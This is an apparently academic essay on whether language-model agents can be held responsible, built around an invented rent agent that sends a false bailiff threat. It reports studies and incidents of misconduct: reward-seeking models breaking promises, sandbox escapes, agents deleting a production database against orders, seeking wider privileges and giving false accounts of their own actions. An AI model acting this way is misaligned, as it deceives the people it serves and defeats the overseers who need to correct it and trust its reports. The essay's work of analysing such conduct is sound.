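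Commitments come in degrees. One vegan eats meat if she is very hungry and there is nothing else on the menu, while another eats it only if she is starving on a desert island. One agent is more strongly committed than another if every constraint that would make the first break the commitment would also make the second break it, and some constraints would make only the second break it. Many pairs can't be ranked. For example, someone who eats meat only to avoid awkwardness is neither more nor less committed than someone who eats it only when the restaurant has nothing else.

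The test can also distinguish weakness of will from a rule with an exception. Two vegans on the island both eat meat, but one thinks it is wrong and the other thinks survival justifies it. Training in self-control might change what the first does, but it would make no difference to the second.

On this account, some language models already have limited commitments. When a user insisted that 3 + 3 is 7, GPT-3 would often agree, while GPT-4 stuck to 6. But many image generators, when asked for a room with no elephant, drew an elephant, apologised when corrected, and drew another. Fleig-Goldstein treats this kind of failure as *competence-undermining*, since the system can't improve enough to count as a responsible agent. Other failures are *excusable* if the agent could not reasonably have overcome the limitation behind them, or *forgivable* if it could have. Oddly, this means that in the rent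 case, a model that stops making false threats once corrected may be blameworthy for the first one, while a model that apologises and then threatens the next tenant is too incompetent to blame.

The standard may be too low. A navigation app that finds a way around every roadblock would seem to have a bounded commitment to getting its user home, but few people would call it loyal. Keshet could also accept every result and still deny that the commitment is the system's own. However, the test separates a tendency that disappears when a prompt changes slightly from one that leads the model to find a new route to the same end. The second kind is a much better candidate for something a model stands for, and it is also more dangerous to the next tenant.

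### Whether design excuses the model

Even if a model has commitments, it got them from a developer. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, compares designing a machine to covert manipulation. In his example, X secretly interferes with Y's mind so that Y can't conceive of doing anything except harming Z. Y does what he wants, but he isn't responsible because X controls what he wants. If X had only removed Y's other options, Y could still have been responsible, since he might have wanted to harm Z anyway. Courtenage thinks design resembles the interference with Y's mind because the makers of a machine need some assurance that it will achieve their goal, so they fix what it seeks and how it decides.

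Adding randomness does not make a machine freer. A person who rolls a die to decide whether to do harm has chosen to rely on the die, but a machine's designers make that choice for it. A machine that rewrites its own code is no freer either, because it judges the changes by the standards it started with. Companies are also designed, through charters and policies, but Courtenage exempts them from this argument because their human members have wills that the design didn't determine.

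He concedes that a weak enough design might leave room for responsibility, but he doesn't say how weak it would have to be. He imagines a robot whose makers tell it only to make people happy by being happy itself, and leave it to learn how from the happy people it meets.

The analogy is hard to apply to language models because X knew which desire he was planting. Developers set up the training but don't specify the tendencies it produces, some of which are unwelcome. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) found that versions of OpenAI's o3 became more inclined during training to side with an automated grader against OpenAI's leadership. Nobody designed that tendency the way Courtenage's makers design a goal. But an unplanned desire isn't necessarily free. If JoJo's father had made him a sadist through neglect, JoJo would have had no more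 control over the result than if his father had intended it.

Another difference is that Y already had values of his own when X interfered with his mind. Training does not override a model's earlier values, because no agent existed before training to hold any. The analogy with manipulation fits better when an attacker hides instructions in a tenant's file, since an investigator can then compare the model's behavior with and without them.

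Manipulation mainly threatens accountability. A model could be deceitful even if its training made it so, just as Watson's man with the squalid childhood could still be cruel. The blogger timfduffy makes a similar argument about degrees of accountability in *Should we consider LLMs morally responsible for their actions?*. A model's actions depend on its weights, its context and chance, much as people's depend on genes, environment and chance. If we hold models accountable at all, poor training or a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) should affect how accountable we hold them, as upbringing can for people.

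Responsibility is not a fixed amount, so finding some in the model does not reduce anyone else's, including the developer's. If a man raises his nephew to pick pockets, the nephew's enthusiasm for stealing doesn't reduce the uncle's guilt, because the uncle instilled it. Similarly, if the model itself is disposed to make false threats, that is a reason to look harder at whoever trained, tested and released it. The developer would have less to explain if the threat had come from a line in the property company's instructions.

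### How well models' values hold

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that models have lasting tendencies, but these depend heavily on the situation and can change between versions. Work from 2025 had already given reasons for caution. Cheung, Maier and Lieder, whom Keshet cites, found that language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decisions. Fleig-Goldstein cites a study by Everitt and colleagues in which models did worse on a task when it was part of a larger one.

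The July 2026 study by Højmark and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research and at OpenAI goes further because it changes one thing and measures the effect. An honest model and a model that only seeks a high score behave identically as long as the grader rewards honesty. To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers did not put these claims in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise a test.

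Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, in a coding task that it could complete only by breaking the promise. The researchers compared an early and a late snapshot from o3's reinforcement learning, with about 300 runs for each result:

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded task completion | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Gap |
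|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87 per cent suggests that the late snapshot mostly tracked the grader's approval, though a tester who saw only the 9 per cent might conclude that it valued keeping promises. The gap also grew in a second scenario, which tempted the model to falsify a report. When the researchers instead used neutral questions of coding style, the model's tendency to side with the grader increased during training, while its choices between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less.

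There is some reason to trust the method. The researchers first tested it on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership, and it mostly identified whom each model was trained to please, though less reliably for the one trained to please users. But the snapshots had no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The increase was also smaller and less certain in two of the four main coding tests. Højmark and colleagues therefore treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a specified range of inputs, rather than a trait it either has or lacks. A complaint handler should be just as specific, and say that a version makes false threats when chasing arrears targets, not that it is dishonest.

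Such a tendency can also change when a developer releases a new version. In November 2026, Kovacs reported in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Anthropic had found the new version of Claude less prone, in controlled tests, to escape its sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. An investigator who tests the new version to explain something an older one did could therefore miss the cause.

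Overall scores can also mislead, because an average over many situations can be low even if the model misbehaves often in one of them. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, the company's automated assessment found a low overall level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of the earlier Opus 4.8. New versions also don't improve in every area. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the model did better than Opus 5 in long conversations about biological weapons but worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 describes that model's safety results as mixed compared with those of Mythos 5.

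Models with different names can have the same dispositions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. If Fable refuses a request that Mythos carries out, the difference may come entirely from the safeguards.

### The rerun test

These findings suggest a procedure for the complaint handler, who will probably need an engineer and may need the developer's help:

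1. Recover the exact model version, instructions, files, tools and sampling settings, and build a copy of the system that can't send real emails.
2. Run the original situation 100 times without changing anything, and count the false threats.
3. Change one factor, run it another 100 times, and restore that factor before changing the next.
4. Repeat the original situation with earlier and later versions of the model.
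5. If a tendency shows up, block its usual outlet and see whether it finds another.

In an invented version of the rent case, the records contain three things that could have prompted the threat: an old line in the company's instructions telling the agent to warn tenants about bailiffs, the tenant's file, which wrongly records a court order, and the arrears target. The table gives four possible sets of results, each showing how many letters out of 100 threaten to send bailiffs.

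| Change | Chance output | Instruction followed | Misleading input | Model's own tendency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 94 | 90 | 62 |
| Reword the instructions, same meaning | 1 | 93 | 91 | 58 |
| Remove the line about bailiffs | 2 | 4 | 88 | 60 |
| Correct the court record | 3 | 95 | 3 | 64 |
| Remove the arrears target | 1 | 92 | 87 | 11 |
| Remove the hospital note | 2 | 94 | 92 | 63 |
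| Use the previous model version | 2 | 91 | 92 | 9 |

With two threats in 100 runs and no change that makes a difference, the letter looks like a fluke, and it would be unfair to call the model deceitful. The model could still be unsafe. Even if another 100 runs produced no threats, the true rate could be as high as about 3 per cent, or up to 300 threats a year at a company that sends 10,000 letters annually.

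When removing the line about bailiffs almost eliminates the threats, the instruction explains the letter. This doesn't fully clear the model, because a readiness to lie on request is also a disposition. Here the previous version obeyed just as often, but if it had refused 90 times, the new version's obedience would be worth investigating. The results for misleading input count less against the model. It stops threatening tenants when the court record is correct, so at worst it trusted the record too readily.

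The last column is the one that supports attributing the letter to the model. The drop from 62 to 58 after the rewording means little, since chance can easily produce a gap of up to about 14 between two counts of this size. The drop from 62 to 11 without the target is far too big to be due to chance. If the target only adds threats, about 51 of the 62 (82 per cent) depended on it, so this letter probably did too. The count of 9 for the previous version shows that most or all of the tendency came with the update.

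To see whether this is more than a habit, the investigator could add a filter that blocks any email mentioning bailiffs. If 55 letters in 100 then falsely threaten to contact the tenant's employer, the model is still putting the target ahead of honesty, and Fleig-Goldstein would see evidence of a commitment. If only 3 contain any false threat and the rest offer payment plans, the tendency was narrow. The investigator could also give the agent a lawful tool that collects the same money. If the model switches to the tool in 95 of 100 runs, it was probably threatening people for lack of a better option. If it keeps threatening them, it may have a preference for doing so.

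Changing one factor at a time can miss causes when either is enough without the other. If the line about bailiffs and the false court record would each produce the threat alone, removing only one will leave the count near 90. If no single change lowers a high count much, the investigator should remove the likely causes together.

A bigger problem is that a model may behave better because it recognises the rerun as a test, so a high count is stronger evidence than a low one. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an analysis in which Anthropic looked for signs of this recognition inside its models during automated audits. Awareness of being tested appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic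 gives little or no estimate of how far, or in which direction, this awareness changes the model's behaviour. An investigator can give the model fewer clues by using the real files and instructions, and can add an obvious sign of testing to see whether the count falls. Changing the model's beliefs through training, as Højmark and colleagues did, requires access that a property company is unlikely to have.

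Removing the hospital note changes the count only from 62 to 63, so the tenant's illness made no detectable difference to whether she got a threat. This result is harder to interpret because the counts would be the same whether the model failed to register the note or registered it and gave it no weight.

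## Asking the model for its reasons

The reruns did not show whether the model that wrote the rent letter had registered the hospital note at all. If a human rent collector had written the letter, the complaint handler would ask him. He might lie, but he would at least be the person who made the decision. A model will also answer, quickly and fluently, but its answer may have little to do with how it produced the letter.

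An agent's answer is useful to whoever asks only if the agent meets three requirements. It needs *access* to the reasons it actually acted on, which may differ from the reasons that would look good. An amnesiac lacks this access. It needs the *honesty* to report those reasons even when they are discreditable, which a liar lacks. It also needs the capacity for *revision*, which means that after hearing a criticism, it can stand by its judgement or change it, and then act accordingly. A man who apologises every week for driving home drunk, and then does it again, lacks this capacity.

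Smith would not excuse the amnesiac, since on her view people can be answerable for judgements they no longer remember. People's access to their own reasons is also far from perfect. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) cites psychological research in which people gave plausible but invented accounts of their own thinking, and failed to notice that someone had swapped the outcome of their choice. It would be unfair to demand flawless self-knowledge from a model. But a person who invents a reason usually has to stand by it afterwards, so other people can hold her to it, and it is less clear that this is true of a model.

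### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. It reads like a record of deliberation, so it is the obvious place to look for a model's reasons. Researchers test whether it can be trusted by adding something to the prompt that pushes the model towards a particular answer, then checking whether the written reasoning mentions it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an early experiment in which the correct answer to every example in the prompt was listed first, and the models began to favour the first option. Reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to think at length, disclose such influences more often than other models, but *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which they mentioned relying on a hint less than 20 per cent of the time.

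A model can also work backwards from an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model that had seen a hint that the answer was 4, and came up with an intermediate value of 0.8 because it would lead to 4. Another model wrongly calculated the longest side of a triangle as 16, then used the correct value of 13 to calculate the perimeter without mentioning the change, so the correction must have happened outside the written steps.

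An omission doesn't always mean the account is false. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) discusses work by Zaman and Srivastava, who suggest that a model may leave out an influential cue because it has a limited budget for reasoning. According to research cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. But a short email about rent takes little reasoning, so the reasoning written for it deserves less trust than the steps of a difficult calculation. By late 2026, the strongest models were also solving more hard problems without writing out their reasoning.

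Some tools translate a model's internal activity into text without relying on the model's own account. A natural language autoencoder, for example, describes a pattern of activity in words and then tries to rebuild the pattern from the description. In the rent case, such a tool might show that something about a hospital was active while the model wrote the threat. However, the tool's score depends on how well it rebuilds the pattern, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that a description can score well without being a faithful explanation. The word "hospital" might correctly identify a state without showing what the state did. Anthropic runs monitors based on tools that translate internal activity, but Jack Lindsey wrote in a December 2026 update on its interpretability team's priorities that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line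 of defence.

### What models can report about themselves

A model might still know things about itself that its written reasoning leaves out, and there is some evidence that models do. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. The model made better predictions than a second model trained on data about the first one's behaviour, which suggests that it was using information the second model lacked. In *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), frontier models also showed privileged access to their own policies (how they tend to respond), although success on one task did not easily carry over to another. But when Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical, a model's answers matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

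Knowing how you tend to behave is also different from knowing why you acted as you did on a particular occasion. To study the second kind of knowledge, researchers add a pattern to a model's internal activity and ask whether it notices anything. Because they added the pattern, they know the right answer. Models sometimes detect the change, but *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* notes that they can't reliably distinguish it from a manipulation of their input, so they may be noticing only that something is odd.

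*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (November 2026) reports a failure of this kind. The researchers injected a pain state into a model, and it changed the model's behaviour. They could still detect the state at the point where the model forms its answer, and they could train the model to name it without error. Yet none of the ways of asking they tried, including asking while the state was present, produced more reports of it than matched controls did, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

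Training may improve a model's self-knowledge, but it can also produce a convincing imitation of it. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary training leads models to base their reports on signals that correlate with the internal state but have no causal connection to it. Similarly, a person might say he is hungry because it is lunchtime, and often be right. When the researchers altered the internal values during training and taught the model to report the altered values, its reports became more accurate, particularly on unfamiliar data. A complaint handler can't tell from the wording of an answer which kind of training produced it.

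### Training models to admit misconduct

Training a model to be honest has proved easier than training it to have access to its own reasons. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to produce a second output, called a confession, after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate grader rewards the confession only for honesty, and the confession does not affect the reward for the main answer. Across tests OpenAI designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4 per cent of cases.

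The 4.4 per cent is a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well, so the share of misdeeds that go unconfessed is higher. If a model misbehaved in a fifth of all cases, it would have failed to confess 22 per cent of its misdeeds.

In one experiment, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The grader was bad at counting, and the model learned to fool it by writing "(12)" after sentences that were not 12 words long. The same grader scored the model's confessions, but these became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly every failure. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that this happens because an honest admission is easier to write, and easier for a grader to check, than an elaborate lie. When the model still failed to confess, it was usually confused, for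 example because it had not realised that it had made a mistake.

Training a model to admit errors can also lead it to admit things the training did not cover. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained models to make factual errors and then admit them. The models became more likely to reveal hidden objectives when interrogated, even when pressured in the prompt to conceal them.

Confessions are better evidence that a model broke a rule than of why it did. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model had a reason to underperform, because developers would supposedly not deploy it if it scored above 50 per cent. After training, it often admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not explicitly say that it did so to avoid crossing that threshold. Barak and colleagues also found that a monitor was often worse at detecting the influence of a hint or a bias from confessions than from the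 chain of thought. A model may also confess honestly to what people ask about and omit what they did not think to ask.

A model can also be honest with one audience and dishonest with another. *Trilemma* (2026) studies agents that have to balance honesty, confidentiality and getting a task done. In one case, an agent acting for an employee called Alice posts in a shared channel that she has no experience of staged software rollouts, although she has told a colleague that she has done two. The agent recognises that its post is false and considers correcting it publicly, but leaves it up because it is useful. It is completely candid with Alice about this. If the rent agent works the same way, it might give the property company a truthful account and the tenant a false one.

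Some agents admit their mistakes without being asked. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* ("I broke something", September 2026) reported a developer's claim that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had deleted 48,218 of his working files in under two minutes. The agent had mistaken pointers to the files for copies. According to the developer, it then told him to stop and read its message, because it had broken something. Few admissions are this clear. When *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined what cheating agents told their users, an automatic keyword search missed most of the partial disclosures, so the study had to switch to a method that looked at more than keywords.

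### Whether criticism changes conduct

A model may have access to its reasons and report them honestly without changing its behavior. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six models to match written answers to the ages of their writers. At the end of 603 sessions, it gave the model the correct answers and asked it to explain its reasoning. DeepSeek V4 named its bias most fluently but was also the most affected by it, with the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence. But the sessions were independent, so a model could not carry an insight from one to the next, and the study did not test whether a model would do better on a second try in the same conversation.

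*Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) explains how a model could accept a criticism and still keep its conclusion. An agent correctly finds a security hole in some software, then gets a warning that gives it good reason to doubt its finding. The part of the agent that assesses its own reasoning accepts the warning, but the agent still believes the finding. A designer could install a veto that withdraws any conclusion the self-assessment rejects, or train the agent by rewarding it whenever its conclusions and self-assessments agree. The training doesn't determine which of the two will change, so a rent agent might stop threatening tenants or might stop finding anything wrong with threats.

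The complaint handler can test whether criticism changes the agent's behavior. Suppose the model makes false threats to 62 tenants in 100, as in the last column of the rerun table. The handler explains to the agent that its letter was wrong, and the agent agrees. The handler then makes 100 copies of that conversation and gives each copy another tenant's file. If only 5 copies make a false threat, the criticism had an effect. But a new instance has not seen the criticism and will still make false threats at the old rate. The agent's promise "I will not do this again" therefore holds for that conversation at most, unless the agent saves the lesson in its memory or someone changes its instructions or weights.

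Other copies should get a mistaken criticism, for example that the letter was too gentle. An agent that agrees with both critics is not revising a judgement, just as GPT-3 was not when it accepted that 3 + 3 is 7.

### The Replit agent's account of itself

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an AI coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it then deleted his live database (Fortune, 2025). Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* describes how he questioned it. He first asked, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action ..." The agent said yes and listed what it had done wrong. He later asked it why it had done this, and had it score the damage out of 100.

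| The agent's statement | What came out later | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| It had deleted the live database. | Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data. | True |
| It had violated explicit instructions. | Lemkin's posts support this, and Masad acknowledged the complaint about the freeze. | Well supported |
| It had wiped records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. | Press reports give similar figures but no independent count. | Unconfirmed |
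| It had destroyed "months of work" in seconds. | Lemkin had started using Replit only about a week earlier. | False of the software, though the records may have been older |
| A rollback was impossible, and all versions of the database were gone. | Lemkin tried a rollback, and it worked. | False |
| It had "panicked instead of thinking" when queries came back empty. | None of the reports cites a log or measurement that could confirm this. | Untested |
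| The damage rated 95 out of 100. | There was no agreed scale, and Lemkin recovered the data. | Meaningless as a measurement |

The agent was most reliable about events that left a trace outside the conversation. It was wrong about the rollback, the one point on which Lemkin urgently needed a correct answer. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes his post about discovering the error. The agent could perhaps have looked up the answer, since a description of the rollback feature quoted by The Stack includes "any database changes". Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the options. The public record doesn't show whether the failure was one of honesty or of knowledge.

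Of the model's statements, the claim that it "panicked" sounds most like a reason. In a person, panic disrupts judgement and might partly excuse the act. Experiments on injected states show that a model can have a state that affects its behaviour, so the word could refer to something real. But stories about deleted data often include people who panicked, so a model trained on them could produce the word whatever had happened inside it.

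Lemkin's questioning may have shaped the answers too. In *Do not yell at the language model*, the blogger Goedecke infers from the posts that Lemkin regularly pressed the agent about its mistakes until it admitted to making things up. Goedecke argues that because each new message depends on the earlier ones, an agent that has called itself incompetent becomes more likely to act and write incompetently. He is interpreting the exchange and did not run an experiment, but Lemkin's opening question did contain most of the confession that followed.

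The agent clearly failed to revise its behaviour. According to Gizmodo, it had admitted the day before the deletion to being "lazy and deceptive", and had apologised for disobeying Lemkin's instructions. Two days after the deletion became public, Lemkin tried to freeze the code again, and the agent broke the freeze within seconds. He concluded that the product had no way to enforce one. Engineering changes seemed likely to prevent a repetition. Replit began to separate test databases from live ones automatically and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan and chat.

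### Whether a chatbot's "because" is an assertion

Suppose the rent agent tells the complaint handler, "I mentioned bailiffs because the file recorded a court order." From a person, this would be an assertion, and assertions create obligations to the listener. If you tell a friend that the bank is open on Sunday and she finds it closed, you owe her an apology or an excuse. Löhr argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that chatbots disrupt this practice. Our only words for what they produce are "statement", "promise" and the like, which imply that somebody has taken on a commitment. But it seems absurd to hold the chatbot to that commitment, and there is often nobody else suitable to hold to it. Löhr calls this a *speech act responsibility gap*.

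The usual solution is to treat the chatbot as a proxy for the people or company behind it. Löhr accepts this for purchases. If a voice assistant orders chocolate for you, your contract is with Amazon. But he imagines a future assistant that keeps learning in its owner's home. She tells it to turn on the oven at six and comes home to cold food. Amazon's technicians find no defect, and the company doesn't know why the assistant failed, so it can't give her reasons. Löhr thinks resenting Amazon for this would be inappropriate. We must then either broaden our notion of responsibility to include the chatbot, which he prefers, or admit that we have no idea what chatbots are doing when they seem to speak.

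The argument is weaker for the rent letter, because the property company chose to send letters in its own name and the model's weights did not change after release. Even in the oven case, a company that sells a device knowing it will make mistakes may owe its customers something for them. But Löhr has found a real difficulty with explanations. The property company can vouch for a statement that rent is overdue because it can check its accounts, but it can't vouch in the same way for the agent's statement about why it chose a threat. The proxy view therefore works better for a model's statements about the world than for its statements about itself.

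Leighton (2025), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, proposes a position between Löhr's two options. He distinguishes *norm-sensitivity*, the capacity to track and adapt to the norms of language, from *norm-responsibility*, the capacity to own commitments and be accountable for them. He thinks language models have a great deal of norm-sensitivity but no norm-responsibility. The rent agent can use "because" correctly to introduce a relevant consideration, and can withdraw that consideration when someone points out a contradiction, so it takes part in giving reasons without being a responsible speaker.

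"None" may be too strong if owning a commitment includes changing one's conduct, since a model can do some of that within a conversation. But the distinction explains why a good answer is poor evidence that the model is answerable. The forum post *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?* points out that everything that could give reasons used to be something people could hold responsible, so nobody had to check for each separately.

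The complaint handler can treat the reason the agent gives as a hypothesis. If he repeats it to the tenant as the explanation, he is asserting it himself and should have grounds for it, whatever other explanations people owe her.

### Taking a model's account

The agent's account is still worth taking, because it can point to causes that nobody has thought of. How much it is worth depends on how the handler obtains it:

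1. **Ask in the original context.** Save the whole conversation, with the same model version, and put questions to copies of it before anyone tells the agent that it did something wrong. Barak and colleagues note that a model questioned this way can draw on its internal activity from the original task, though they have not yet measured how much this helps.
2. **Put open questions.** "What led to the wording of this email?" is better than "Why did you lie to a sick woman?" Then go through a fixed list: which instructions applied, what in the file mattered, what else the agent considered, and what it is unsure of.
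3. **Sample several answers.** Put the same question to 20 separate copies, so that no answer influences the next. A short apology or a promise, if one appears, needs no follow-up at this stage.
4. **Compare the answers with the logs.** Check each factual claim separately, including the times, the files the agent opened and the permissions it had.
5. **Test the stated reason.** Change whatever the agent named as decisive and rerun the case. *Position* (2026) proposes a similar test for written reasoning, which counts as faithful only if the model's behaviour on the changed input fits the reason it gave.
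6. **Record the result as evidence.** Note the exact questions, the number of answers and the outcome of each check. An admission without independent support should not settle the matter.

The fixed list matters because an agent that explains itself unprompted may repeat the view of events that led to its mistake. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent that installed software without authorisation and tried to gain wider privileges. Unprompted, it reported a technical failure due to a missing component, as if the block that stopped it were a problem to solve. In a structured debrief, it described the episode much more explicitly as a breach of policy. The paper recommends structured questioning for this reason. But it covers a single incident, and the questions may have influenced the second account, so an investigator should keep both accounts.

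Suppose 14 of the 20 copies of the rent agent give the court order in the file as the reason for their threats. The copies share the same weights, so they may all be making the same mistake. If the reruns came out as in the last column of the rerun table, correcting the court record made no real difference, so the court order did not cause the threats, however many copies cite it.

Several signs suggest that an answer is invented:

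- It repeats the wording of the question, as the Replit agent's admission did.
- It changes when the question implies a different culprit.
- It contains details that can't be right, such as months of work in a project that began the week before.
- It refers to a feeling or a motive that nothing in the logs or the reruns supports.
- It states firmly what the system can't do, when nobody has tried.
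- A different model that has only read the transcript gives the same explanation just as confidently. The agent's answer then adds nothing that an outsider could not have guessed.

If the handler asks whether the agent noticed the hospital note, the agent will probably say yes, because the question has just drawn attention to it. An open question about what mattered in the file is better. But the note is still in the context when the agent answers, so even a copy that mentions it unprompted may be giving it weight for the first time. To find out whether the model took the note into account while writing the threat, an investigator would have to look at its internal activity at that moment.

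## Deciding whether a sanction can hold a model to account

Suppose an investigator found that the model had registered the hospital note and given it no weight. The tenant might want something to happen to whatever threatened her. If a human rent collector had written the letter, his employer could dismiss him or a court could fine him, and he would mind. The developer can retrain the model, and the property company can take away the model's email account or stop using it. But these steps may only repair or replace a faulty product, without holding anything to account.

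### Sparrow's argument from suffering

The best-known argument that nobody can punish a machine is in Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007), which asks who is responsible when an autonomous weapon is involved in an atrocity. Sparrow argues that we can hold someone responsible for a crime only if we can punish them, and that we can punish only something that can suffer. A machine that can't suffer therefore can't bear responsibility, whatever its owners do to it. Sparrow also rules out holding the programmers or commanders responsible. Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, calls the combined argument the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

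Building a machine that can suffer would not solve Sparrow's problem. Armies want robots partly so that they can risk machines instead of soldiers. If the machine could suffer, its welfare would matter too, and sending it to be destroyed would need as much justification as sending a soldier. The dilemma is milder for a rent agent because it isn't sent into battle, but a company that believed its agent could suffer would still have to think hard before copying it to a second office or deleting it.

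Nobody has established that current models can suffer. The injected pain state that changed a model's behaviour, for example, may not have caused any suffering. Sparrow's conclusion also depends on what punishment is for. Something without feelings can't be made to suffer as it deserves. But if the purpose of punishment is to prevent the next atrocity, suffering is only the means that works on people, and something else might work on machines.

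Whether a sanction is fair also depends on whether it causes suffering. Watson thought sanctions unfair to people who had no reasonable opportunity to avoid them, because sanctions hurt. Retraining a model that feels nothing and has nothing to lose can't be unfair in this way, even if its training made the threat inevitable. The developer therefore doesn't need to settle whether such a model deserves retraining before retraining it.

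### Holding responsible and being responsible

In *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, Tigard (2021) replies to Sparrow by looking at what people do when they hold others responsible. Responsibility can be seen as a property that an agent has or lacks, whatever anyone thinks, or as a practice in which people become responsible partly because others hold them so. Tigard doesn't fully commit to either view, but the second lets him extend the practice to machines. Punishment can aim at results, so restricting or rewriting a system after it does harm can count as holding it responsible. Companies already pay fines, even though they are unlikely to feel remorse.

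Tigard admits that these mechanisms fall short of the responsibility we ascribe to people, and that some philosophers will find an account based on consequences unsatisfying. He also expects sanctions to work less well on a system more intelligent than the humans imposing them. But he thinks a machine can be responsible in one of Shoemaker's three senses without the other two, so it need not resemble a human offender in every respect.

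In *The Mandatory Ontology of Robot Responsibility*, Champagne objects that people hold someone responsible because they think he *is* responsible. He imagines a tourist in China whom officials arrest as a spy. When they ask where a secret briefcase is, the tourist truthfully says he doesn't know, which is also what a spy would say. State television broadcasts the story, and a billion people blame him. Their blame can't make him guilty or give him knowledge of the briefcase. Champagne thinks robots are in the tourist's position, since they lack the mental states that would make them blameworthy, however well they imitate someone who has them.

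Champagne also accuses Tigard of using "suffer" in two senses. A system can suffer consequences, as a bridge suffers damage, without experiencing anything. He expects trials of robots to look even more absurd than the medieval European trials of inanimate objects. In his view, something can bear responsibility only if it has "skin in the game", and a robot has nothing vital to gain or lose.

The tourist's case is a good argument against the idea that blame can create guilt. Champagne also assumes that robots lack the relevant states, but the case doesn't show this, and Semler's and Fleig-Goldstein's accounts of agency give some reason to question it. Tigard's practical proposal remains mostly intact, because withdrawing a dangerous system may be worthwhile even if the system is guilty of nothing. The remaining disagreement is about whether to call the withdrawal punishment. Using that word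 could do harm if the tenant hears that the model has been "punished" and stops asking what the property company did.

### Robots that follow the rules

Dane Gogoshin's *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* (2021) offers a different defence of robot responsibility. Like Shoemaker, Gogoshin starts from Strawson's reactive attitudes, but thinks they are a less reliable guide to people's motives than Shoemaker supposes. For example, a man promises to help a friend move house, then stays at a sports bar to watch the end of a match. His friend finds out and resents him. The resentment stings, so the man is more likely to keep his next promise. But breaking the promise would have been wrong even if the friend had never learned why he did it. The man now has two reasons to keep his promises, that breaking them is wrong and that resentment stings, and other people can't see which one he acts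 on.

Gogoshin concludes that our responsibility practices mainly condition behaviour, and that they require only the capacity to behave reliably according to moral norms. A robot with that capacity would therefore be morally responsible. Having been programmed would not disqualify it, since people programme one another, more weakly, through praise and blame. Praise and blame work only on people who are sensitive to approval and disapproval, but a machine could come to follow the same norms without such feelings.

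She concedes that robots don't fit the whole practice, because they can't feel guilty and nobody can forgive them. Blaming them would leave a "blame vacuum" and could turn them into scapegoats. She therefore proposes "alternative accountability structures", institutions that make amends when the wrongdoer can't. She would create them for people too, since someone struggling with addiction or a mental disorder may also be unable to give a victim what the victim wants. In the rent case, a compensation scheme could repay the tenant's loan without anyone having to extract an apology from the model.

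By Gogoshin's standard, the model that makes false threats in 62 runs out of 100 would not count as responsible in this respect, because it does not reliably follow the norm against lying to tenants, while one that makes them in 2 runs might. She accepts the same result for people, holding that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the relevant capacity. Her account is therefore more useful for explaining why a well-behaved robot belongs in the moral community than for deciding how a complaint handler should deal with a badly behaved one.

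### What a sanction is for

Sparrow and Tigard can both be right if they are thinking of different purposes. A sanction can serve at least four:

- **Desert**: the wrongdoer gets the hard treatment that the act merits.
- **Deterrence**: the prospect of the sanction makes misconduct a bad bargain, for this agent or for others.
- **Correction**: the sanction changes the tendency that led to the act.
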